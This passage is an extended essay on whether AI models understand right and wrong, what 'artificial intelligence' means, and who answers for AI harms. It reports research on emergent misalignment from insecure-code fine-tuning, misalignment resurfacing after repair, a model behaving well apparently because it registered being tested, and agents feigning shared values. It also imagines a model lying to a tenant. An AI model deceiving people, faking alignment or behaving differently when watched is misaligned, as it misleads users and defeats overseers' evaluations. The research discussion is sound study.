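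Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, object that some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. They used twenty dilemmas from after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies so it could match his style. Their 187 raters included academics who worked on ethics and members of the clergy. Raters who saw one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who saw both chose GPT-4's 57 percent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but only eleven of them were in this part of the study, so their result could easily be due to chance.

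The model's advantage therefore seems smaller when its style resembles the expert's, although the studies also asked different questions. Labels affect which advice people prefer, too. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 72.6 percent wanted a human adviser before reading any advice. After reading both pieces of advice, 53.2 percent preferred the human's when the sources were labeled, compared with 46.3 percent when the sources were hidden.

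These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models only produce moral nonsense. The second of Alison Hills's six abilities is explaining a moral conclusion in one's own words, and the results suggest that a model can write what someone with that ability would write. They provide little evidence about the other five, because the raters never altered a dilemma to see whether the advice changed in the right way.

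### Agreeing with people, and agreeing for no reason

Other researchers compare models' moral judgements with those of large groups. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and the later GPT-4o, predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the ratings but differed clearly from the human average in 52 situations. This is possible because correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If people rate three acts 2, 4 and 6, and a model predicts 1, 5 and 9, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is wrong.

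The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. This doesn't show that they misunderstood the acts, since a strict person who understood them might also rate the bad ones more harshly. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas and found that the models matched people's judgements well where people largely agreed. Where people were divided, the models did not capture the range of views, and they relied on a narrower set of values than people did. A system that had mainly learned which verdicts are popular would show this pattern, but so might a thoughtful person with definite opinions, who has no duty to represent the range of public opinion.

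A moral judgement is hard to defend if it changes for no reason. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to dilemmas could depend on whether the researchers labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld, because the presentation of the options biased the results. A model that chooses to save the passengers when that option is labelled "Case 1" may have no preference about the passengers.

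The problem may be smaller in larger models, as it was with the parliamentary votes. Still, researchers can't treat one answer to one wording as a model's moral view.

### From verdicts to reasons

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that researchers had focused too much on verdicts and too little on the quality of the reasoning. Two models may both answer "400 dollars", one because of the carpet's age and the other because half of 800 sounds like a fair compromise. They would give different answers if the carpet were six years old.

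Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, therefore score separate parts of a model's reasoning, such as whether it identifies the morally relevant features, gives them sensible weight and combines them into a judgement. They use the work of professional ethicists as a standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* uses no human standard. It looks for structural conditions that it says a system must meet before anyone can align it with particular values, and finds that AI agents built on language models do not meet them. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that tests reach different conclusions about what models can do because they define moral competence differently.

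Much of the disagreement is about whether models notice morally important facts that nobody has pointed out. In *Decision-makers without Reasons*, a doctoral thesis from March 2026, Joris Graff argues that AI systems lack the skill to "see" such facts, that nobody has written this skill down as rules, and that people therefore can't trust the systems to behave well across a wide range of situations. The Cosmos Institute essay on frontier models, however, says that today's best models appear to have this skill and are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

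A useful experiment might be for the letting agency to give a model forty emails and ask it only to calculate the charge for the carpet. One email, mainly about parking, mentions that a leak had already rotted the carpet before the tenant moved in. A model that stops and reports the leak has noticed something its instructions did not mention. If it did this for many kinds of buried fact, in disputes unlike any in its training, Graff's general claim would be hard to defend. A dilemma in a questionnaire can't test this, because its author has already picked out the facts that matter.

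### Bad code and bad character

Some of the best evidence about what models have learned comes from training them to do something wrong. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues took finished models and trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The requests in the examples did not ask for unsafe code, and the answers did not mention the holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

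They also trained models on the same code but changed the requests so that it appeared to be for a computer security class. The bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and its apparent purpose seems to matter. If the same were true of bills, a model trained to secretly overcharge tenants might start to give dangerous advice about medicines, but a model trained on the same bills as examples for a course on spotting fraud would not.

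*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists follow-up studies that produced the effect with bad medical advice and with tricks for getting high scores without doing the task. Other studies found it in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some researchers located internal features that correspond to a persona, a type of character in whose voice the model writes, and showed that these features help cause the behaviour.

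There are two main explanations for why training a model on code with hidden flaws also changes its unrelated behaviour. The first is that the model treats the training examples as evidence about their author. Competent code with hidden flaws suggests a malicious programmer, so the model shifts towards writing as a malicious person would on every topic. The second is that training changes the numbers inside the model that help with the narrow task, and some of those numbers also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

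*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a result that fits the first explanation better. When researchers spread a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects, broad misalignment increased. Someone who gives bad advice about code, medicine and money is more likely to be malicious than someone who gives bad advice only about code. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open, because different combinations of models, data and training methods support different explanations.

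### Is there a general representation of bad conduct?

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers. A concept has a linear representation if adding one fixed pattern to that list makes the concept stronger, whatever the subject. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research in which different kinds of bad fine-tuning led towards the same linear representation of general misalignment. This general change was also more stable and fitted the training examples better than a change confined to the narrow task, so models apparently learn general misalignment more easily.

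This suggests that models have some general representation of bad conduct, formed before the fine-tuning, but it may not be a single thing. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites a finding that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice tended to recommend harmful acts. It also reports that the measured amount of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Some apparent wickedness may be loss of ability, since a damaged model also gives bad advice.

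A model can have such a representation without understanding what makes conduct bad. A historian can learn which acts Victorians considered indecent and classify new ones correctly without sharing or even understanding their reasons. A model might likewise learn which acts people condemn and which kinds of people commit them.

The breadth of emergent misalignment is, in one respect, evidence that models do not understand right and wrong. Insecure code is wrong because it exposes people to theft, which has almost nothing to do with why praising a dictator is wrong. Someone with a good grasp of both reasons would have no cause to move from writing insecure code to praising dictators. The connection makes sense as a guess about character, since a person who does one bad thing on purpose may well do others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* mentions that training on outdated bird classifications,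 which had no moral content, also caused unexpected shifts in a model's apparent identity. Emergent misalignment therefore seems better evidence that models represent kinds of authors than that they grasp reasons.

The security class is some evidence against this conclusion. To respond differently to the same code, a model has to use information about the code's purpose, which is morally relevant. This shows a small amount of what Haas and colleagues mean by competence, even though the model used it to become worse. A villain may understand right and wrong perfectly well, so the fact that training can turn a model bad is stronger evidence about its commitments than about its understanding.

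### Concepts that a model is ready to use

A model's written explanation of a decision might play no part in that decision. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides some evidence about this from inside Anthropic's Claude models.

Most of what the human brain does, such as keeping a person upright, happens without the person's awareness. According to global workspace theory, information becomes available for speech, planning and reasoning when it enters a shared "workspace" that many brain processes can access. Gurnee and colleagues started from this theory and looked for internal representations in language models that do a similar job.

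They used a method called the Jacobian lens. Let *h* be the list of numbers at some layer of the model. The researchers calculated how a tiny change in *h* would affect the numbers at the last layer, both at that point in the text and at later points. The model computes its next word from these last-layer numbers. They averaged the effects over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, *J*. Multiplying *J* by *h* gives a rough estimate of what *h* disposes the model to say, which the researchers can turn into a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words, whether or not it does so in a particular case.

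When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it wrote only the numbers. As the model counted, the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the instructions nor the answer. Only a small part of the model's internal activity was like this. When the researchers suppressed that part, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

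One experiment bears directly on moral reasons. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly, and the lens now showed words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" while it worked. When the researchers removed those representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

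In this case, the concepts the model would have used to explain itself also influenced what it did. That is not true of a spreadsheet or a parrot, and it weakens the general claim that a model's talk about ethics is unconnected to its conduct. But it does not show that the model understands why honesty matters, since moral principles also influence the woman who is fair only because she fears hell.

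Another result is less encouraging for moral tests. During some safety evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had registered that it was being tested. Removing these representations sometimes led to malicious behaviour that had not appeared before, so some of the model's good conduct seems to have depended on treating the situation as unreal.

The workspace is relevant to access consciousness, not to feeling, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any experience accompanies it. Someone who agrees with Jen Semler that a robot with only access consciousness could be a moral agent can see the workspace as one of the things such an agent might need. Someone who agrees with Carissa Véliz will reply that the word "pain" can be active in a machine that has never felt pain.

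The comparison with the brain is also imperfect. In a language model, information passes through the layers once for each word, whereas loops that return signals play an important role in the theory. The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. Anthropic was also studying its own product, although it invited outside comment. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the company was still revising the work in early summer, partly in response to their questions.

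### Fickle competence

Luise Müller, a philosopher at the Free University of Berlin, thinks that AI agents may already be morally competent in a sense, but that their competence is "fickle". In *AI Agents and the Hard Problem of Moral Normativity*, the summary of a talk, she starts from agents that pretend to share people's values while secretly pursuing other aims. Such an agent can evidently work out what ethical standards require, or it couldn't pretend so well, but it has no tendency to treat them as binding. Müller calls this the hard problem of moral normativity, and she suggests that engineers need a different conception of an agent, one in which norms are part of what makes something an agent.

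*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows how competence can be unreliable even without pretence. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The repaired model gave almost no bad answers on the standard test for emergent misalignment. But when the researchers added an instruction that resembled the original coding task, it again gave a substantial share of bad answers to two of the test's eight questions. The repair had worked mainly in situations that didn't resemble the bad training.

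A morally irrelevant feature of the prompt determined how this model behaved, so it was not competent in the roadmap's sense on those questions. It is less clear whether it lacked understanding. Many people who are honest at work cheat at cards, even though they know what cheating is. But in people, a motive such as money or the pleasure of winning usually explains the difference. For the repaired model, it is simpler to suppose that training had tied its good conduct to certain kinds of text than that it wanted something from a coding prompt.

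Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that people who want to use language models need not settle whether the models understand right and wrong. He assumes that they do not, and calls them simulations of moral agency. In his view, deployment should depend on whether a system reliably behaves roughly as a human moral agent would. It should respond to morally relevant factors, accept correction and give explanations that satisfy the people concerned. He proposes ten criteria, including sensitivity to context and fidelity to a set of values, and illustrates them with imaginary dilemmas for a self-driving public bus.

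Brophy takes the same practical view of explanations. A model's account of its decision may be made up afterwards, but he thinks it can still be a good justification if other people can examine it and find it sound. This is reasonable up to a point. A tenant can judge whether 400 dollars is fair by assessing the argument about the carpet's age, however the model found it. But she can't use that argument to predict what the model will charge for the curtains unless it influenced the decision.

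Haas and colleagues would probably make the same point about behaviour, since they expect moral competence to be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well at scale. Suppose a model passes a thousand independent tests. If it really failed in 0.3 percent of such cases, it would pass them all only about 5 percent of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent, but only for cases drawn from the same range as the tests. A thousand tests without a coding prompt would not show how often the repaired GPT-4o fails when given one.

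Brophy admits that present tools can't rigorously guarantee good behaviour and that several of his criteria are hard to measure outside the laboratory. How much these limits matter depends on the job. A letting agency that uses a model only to price damaged carpets can test it on most of the cases that will arise. Graff, despite his doubts, thinks that machines may respond adequately to moral considerations within such limited domains. Haas and colleagues consider decisions such as who should receive an organ transplant, where a patient's circumstances may be unlike anything the testers thought of.

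## Does the name "artificial intelligence" require understanding and judgement?

The researchers who introduced the name "artificial intelligence" did not require a system to understand right and wrong. A program that works out the fair charge for a carpet does something that used to take a person, whether or not it understands why the charge is fair. People have disagreed since the 1950s about whether such performance deserves the word "intelligence". The everyday argument against using the word is that a system that doesn't understand right and wrong isn't really intelligent.

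### A name for what machines can do

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) planned a two-month study of "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. These goals do not include understanding or telling right from wrong. The word "simulate" also leaves open whether such a machine would be intelligent or would only behave as if it were.

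The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* credits John McCarthy, one of the four, with a better-known definition, in which the aim is to get machines to do things that people would call intelligent in a human. In a fuller copy of the proposal by McCarthy and colleagues, this definition appears in an appended mailing list. The list mentions people who had attended the summer project, so it presumably dates from after the summer of 1956.

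The definition is looser than it looks. A woman who multiplied 3,540,675,445 by 7,076,345,687 in her head would be considered a prodigy, but nobody is impressed when a cheap laptop does the same calculation. We would expect the woman to have other abilities, because we know roughly what people who can do this are like, whereas the machine may be able to do nothing else. McCarthy (2007) later described AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, and defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. That is still a standard of performance, though a much broader one than arithmetic.

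In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing tried to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a test. He wrote that if the answer depended on how people use the words, a Gallup poll could settle it, which he thought absurd. In his test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying them after five minutes.

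*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports a version of the game that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran with five-minute conversations. When they told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, interrogators took it for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual human. This result came about 25 years later than Turing predicted, but it went well beyond his threshold.

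Turing also answered the objection that performance isn't enough. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on an extreme version of this view, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. He said people avoid this problem by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he suspected that Jefferson would extend the convention to a machine that could answer an examiner's questions about its sonnet.

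Turing listed "tell right from wrong" among the things people say no machine will ever do. He thought people usually offered no support for such claims and were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job. He also conceded that a machine might do something that ought to count as thinking and still fail his test, because it thought too differently from a person. Passing the test is therefore at most a sufficient condition for thinking.

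The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the capacity to do the right thing at the right time, in response to the opportunities and challenges of a situation. She traces this definition to George Romanes's 1882 book on animal behaviour. "Artificial" adds only that people made the intelligent system, which for her means that people are responsible for it. She complains that writers who want to evade regulation or responsibility add sentience and consciousness to the definition. Some writers may have that motive, but the Vatican adds similar conditions and also insists on human responsibility.

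"Right" in Bryson's definition doesn't mean morally right. A program that drafts a convincing threat to a tenant as soon as she misses a deadline does the right thing at the right time for an unscrupulous landlord. The definition also allows for very small amounts of intelligence, since a thermostat responds to the cold when it should. But Bryson excludes algorithms themselves, because an algorithm, like a recipe, does nothing until something physical carries it out.

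### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against inferring understanding from performance. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the shapes and pass back others. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, although he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a program operates on the shapes of symbols and understanding requires knowing what they mean.

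If a tenant passed in a question about her carpet, she might get back the characters for "you owe half the price". The answer could be fair, but the man wouldn't know it was about a carpet. In Searle's terms, he would have made no judgement about the carpet, because a judgement has to be about something for the person who makes it.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the steps in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

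Searle's answer assumes that if anything in the man's head understood Chinese, the man would too. A critic can deny this, since one computer can run two programs, one with access to information the other never uses. Our confidence that nothing in the room understands may also come from picturing something far simpler than a language model. A model with 100 billion parameters carries out roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word. A man who did one every second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years per word. Searle could reply that doing more steps, or doing them faster, doesn't give them meaning. His critics would say the same of brain cells, none of which understands anything. Searle would answer that brains have causal powers that programs lack, though he never explained in detail what those powers are.

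Searle's argument assumes perfect performance, so no improvement in performance could refute it. He also did not object to much of the field. He accepted what he called weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind, and argued against strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program would literally have a mind.

### Calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected less to the name than to the work people planned to give the machines. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning the user's sentences into questions, and he was alarmed when people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished calculation, which computers can do, from judgement, which he thought draws on a human life that no machine shares. McCarthy had asked what judges know that we can't tell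 a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene. He wrote that people should keep some kinds of thinking for themselves, "however intelligent machines may be made to be", so he could accept calling machines intelligent and still oppose using them as judges.

Weizenbaum used "deciding" for what computers do and "choosing" for what people do. Pope Francis, quoted in the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, used the words the other way round. He said that the machine makes a "technical choice", while human beings "in their hearts are capable of deciding". The two men mean much the same thing, so it is no use asking whether a program "really" decides.

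In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith used "judgement" in yet another sense, to mean careful deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for acting well in it. He called the calculating power of present systems "reckoning". Suppose the agency's inventory describes a new wool carpet, but a photograph shows a worn synthetic one. A reckoning system can compare the two records and flag a mismatch. Someone with judgement knows that both are only records of a real carpet, cares which is true, and may go and look. Smith thought that neither deep learning nor any proposed successor would lead to a system with judgement, though his reasons don't rule one out forever.

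An AI agent can now do part of what Smith wanted by asking the tenant for another photograph before it decides on a figure. Smith would ask whether it does so because the truth matters to it or because training has rewarded such requests. Its behaviour fits both explanations, as it did with acting on moral reasons. But if the system checked the facts wherever a committed person would, even when that meant losing a reward, it would be odd to call this "mere reckoning".

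### Names that promise too much

People who build AI have also criticised its vocabulary. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, warned against "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to show, and may fool himself as well as his readers. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that the program understood. He offered no theory of understanding or judgement, but held that such words should be applied to a program only when its behaviour justifies them.

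If the formula in the landlord's spreadsheet sits in a cell named FAIR_CHARGE, renaming the cell C7 leaves a multiplication and no reason to think the result is fair. Under a similarly neutral name, the "artificial conscience" in the text-adventure experiments would be a number that the program subtracts from its expected reward. A language model is harder to test by renaming, because no programmer wrote a part called UNDERSTAND. Hopeful names are now mostly given to whole models, as in "reasoning model".

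In his lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, Oren Etzioni (2017), who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, called his field "full of grandiose labels". He described AlphaGo, which had beaten a world champion at Go the year before, as a fancy calculator that couldn't play poker, cross a street or talk about Go, and didn't know it had won. He still called it intelligent in a narrow sense, but said it lacked autonomy. Current language models can discuss Go and play some poker, so his complaint about narrowness no longer holds up well, but better scores have done much less to settle whether any program knows that it has won.

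Luciano Floridi takes nearly the opposite view in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), arguing that AI systems can act successfully without needing to be intelligent. This fits the criteria for agents that he and Sanders had proposed, which do not mention mental states. A dishwasher cleans plates without knowing anything about them, partly because engineers have built a box around it that suits the way it works. Floridi thinks AI often succeeds because people adapt its surroundings in a similar way. On this view, people still exercise the judgement, deciding which tasks are worth doing and how to interpret the results.

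If Floridi is right, the everyday argument fails even though its last step is true. In his view, the system isn't intelligent, but it is an agent, and it may pursue the landlord's interest for weeks. Bryson would call a system that succeeds at this intelligent. They disagree partly about what "intelligence" means, but Floridi also makes the factual claim that the system's success depends heavily on surroundings people have prepared.

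### The Vatican's case against the word

The Vatican argues in *Antiqua et Nova* that the word "intelligence" can mislead when people apply it to AI, which is better seen as a product of human intelligence than as an artificial form of it. AI researchers call a system intelligent if it produces appropriate responses, however it arrives at them. Human intelligence, by contrast, belongs to the whole person. Following Thomas Aquinas, the Vatican describes two sides of it, *intellectus*, an intuitive grasp of the truth, and *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to judgement. It grows through the body, relationships and events such as an illness or a reconciliation.

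The Vatican accepts that machines are capable of some kinds of judgement. When it contrasts AI with empathy, it mentions the "analytical judgment in which AI excels". The later encyclical concerns moral judgement, which involves "conscience, personal responsibility, and the recognition of the other as a person" (quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo breaks new ground with encyclical on AI*, 2026). The two texts are compatible, but a critic who quoted only one would misrepresent the Church's position.

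| Whose sense of "judgement" | An example from the carpet dispute |
|---|---|
| Searle | Meaning the carpet by the word "carpet" |
| Weizenbaum | Deciding, from experience of life, whether to pursue a tenant who has just lost her job |
| Smith | Going to see the carpet because the truth about it matters |
| *Antiqua et Nova*, on analysis | Working out 400 dollars from the price and the age |
| Pope Leo XIV, on morality | Treating the tenant as a person who deserves a fair answer |

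Like Searle, Pope Leo XIV denies that AI systems understand what they produce, but his reason is that they lack an affective, relational and spiritual perspective. He grants that their internal representations and processes remain largely unknown. His firm denial is consistent with this if he means a kind of understanding that has to grow out of a shared human life, because we know that no present system has had one. But if that is what he means, we can infer little from his denial about what such a system can work out.

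There is also a moral argument for restricting use of the word "intelligence". The Vatican fears that if people treat human and artificial intelligence as equivalent, they will come to value one another for the work they can do, which would endanger unborn, unconscious and elderly people. This is a reason to be careful, but if a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements, as the Vatican itself holds, a clever machine doesn't reduce it.

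### How European law draws the line

Legislators had to define AI before philosophers agreed on what it is. Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, as long as they can affect something in the physical world or in a virtual one. The system may adapt after its release but doesn't have to. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal blog post, the definition attracted much debate and lobbying, and fines for prohibited practices can reach 7 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

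The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat the capacity to infer as essential to an AI system. Inference here includes both producing an answer from an input and building the system, either by machine learning from data or by methods that reason from knowledge encoded by experts. Understanding, thought and consciousness are not part of the test. The guidelines describe systems that output decisions as automating processes "traditionally handled by human judgement".

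On the other side of the line is basic data processing, which follows fixed rules that people have programmed, without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The European Commission gives these examples, among others, of software outside the definition:

- standard spreadsheet applications "which do not incorporate AI enabled functionalities";
- a database that finds all customers who bought a certain product last month;
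- software that calculates a population average from a survey;
- a dashboard that displays sales without recommending how to improve them.

The deposit spreadsheet is not AI under either definition, because a person wrote the rule and the software only applies it. A program that charged every tenant the average of past awards probably wouldn't count either, because the Commission excludes predictions that a basic statistical rule can match. A language model that answers the same question does count as AI. An agency that calls an AI function from a cell can't rely on the exclusion for spreadsheets just because the file is one.

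Some of the boundaries are awkward. The Commission's example of a classical technique outside the definition is a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by preset rules, although people regarded such programs as a central achievement of AI for decades. Early medical expert systems count as AI even though people wrote down the knowledge they contain, yet the Commission elsewhere mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems". It warns against applying the definition mechanically, and its guidelines don't bind the courts. The legal definition also doesn't depend on who gains from a program. The careless formula isn't AI, but it transfers as much money to landlords as a model with the same bias would.

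### High scores and unsettled questions

Turing asked what machines could do in conversation. Researchers now set them far harder tasks, such as the mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems. The corrections can't plausibly explain most of that rise.

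ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with the unfamiliar. Players enter small game-like environments without instructions and have to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best of the leading models scored about half a percent when the test was released in March. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard software around the model. It scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

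The gap between those two scores recalls the systems reply. If the surrounding software makes so much difference, it isn't clear whether the ability belongs to the model or to the model and the software together. The result also counts against a simple version of Floridi's explanation, because nobody had adapted these games to the system. He could answer that a screen with a few permitted moves is already a much more orderly environment than a rented flat. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

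Agents have done less well on open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish what an admirer of Smith might conclude, that the agents could reckon but not judge. Supervisors also reject plenty of work by human students without doubting that those students are capable of understanding.

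### Facts, words and a change of name

In the 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing whether a dispute is merely verbal by barring the contested word and seeing whether the parties can still find something to disagree about. If two people argue over whether a hot dog is a sandwich, they have little left to dispute once neither may say "sandwich", because they already agree about the bread and the sausage.

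Much of the disagreement between Bryson and the Vatican would disappear if they stopped using the word "intelligence". Both can accept that a system that has never had a childhood calculates the right charge and explains it fluently. Both hold people responsible for what it does. They would still disagree about how far skill at such tasks resembles human thought, but each could accept what the other had observed.

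Other disagreements remain after the ban. Searle and his critics still dispute whether symbols can mean anything to a program, and no definition of intelligence will settle that. Smith's view implies that systems that only reckon will fail at tasks that require caring about the difference between a record and the world, and people can look for such failures. Weizenbaum and McCarthy disagreed about what people should hand over to machines, so they could have agreed on every fact about a program that sentences offenders and still disagreed about whether to use it.

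If everybody replaced the name "artificial intelligence" with "statistical software", the EU could put the new term in Article 3(1) of the AI Act and leave the rest of the definition alone. The model acting for the landlord would write the same emails, and the tenant would have the same grounds for complaint. The new name wouldn't settle whether the software acts or takes sides, since a spreadsheet can favour landlords without being intelligent, and intelligence isn't the reason a barrister favours her client.

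However, people's attitudes might change. In two studies with about 1,000 participants in total, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) described decision-making systems with different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term affected how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. A plainer name might therefore protect a tenant who would otherwise defer to an "intelligent" answer. It could also mislead the letting agency's staff into thinking that software with access to the bank account needs no more supervision than a spreadsheet.

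## Who answers for the side a system takes?

Suppose the letting agency's model, acting for the landlord, falsely tells the tenant that a court has already approved the claim for 800 dollars. Nobody told the model to lie, but the tenant believes it and pays. If the agency calls the model an agent, it can say that the model invented the approval, as if the agency had no part in it. This draws attention away from the people who set the model up. If the agency calls the model a tool, people will look for someone who used it to deceive her, and they won't find one. Calling it a tool hides the fact that none of the people who set it up foresaw what it would do.

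"Who is responsible?" can also mean who caused the loss, who has to explain it, who has to pay for it or who deserves blame. People can owe money for a harm without deserving blame for it. A shop, for example, has to refund a faulty kettle even if it had no reason to suspect the fault. Philosophers who write about machines mostly argue about blame, while civil courts mostly decide who pays.

### The responsibility gap

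Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). A person must have had some control over what happened, must have been able to know that it might happen, and must have acted freely. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn undermine the first two conditions, which leaves a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, extended the argument in 2007. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

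1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Programmers who write every rule can in principle foresee and control what a machine does.
3. Nobody writes the rules of a machine that learns, so its makers and users can't fully predict or control it.
4. So when such a machine does harm, there may be no person whom it is fair to blame.
5. It makes no sense to blame the machine either.
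6. So nobody is to blame, even if the harm is as bad as a crime.

Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. Sparrow's example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose its own targets, and Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer's orders did not determine which targets the aircraft chose. The aircraft can't suffer, so it can't be punished. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths.

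The fourth step is weaker than the third. Even if nobody could have predicted this particular lie to this tenant, someone may have been able to foresee that the model would lie to somebody.

### Knowing the risk

Suppose a company knows from tests that its model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 100,000, and then runs it on a million tasks. It should expect about ten serious wrongs. If the tasks are independent, the probability of none is about *e*⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. The company can't predict which tasks will go wrong, but it can hardly claim to be surprised when some do. Deborah Johnson made the same point about people who release a self-improving worm.

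But a carmaker also knows that some of its cars will kill people, and we don't blame it for every death. We ask whether it tested the brakes and whether the cars were worth the risk. So it is reasonable to expect a company that knows the failure rate to pay, but whether it deserves blame depends on how careful it was. A careful company might then deserve no blame for an outcome that would have been a crime if a person had caused it. Sparrow could say this is the gap he had in mind.

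Experience also changes what people can foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released a worm when worms were new, and it multiplied much faster than he expected. Philosophers could reasonably ask then whether he had been negligent. Nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse today, because people now know how worms behave. If gaps of this kind exist, they may be widest when a technology is new and shrink as accidents accumulate.

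### Agreeing to answer beforehand
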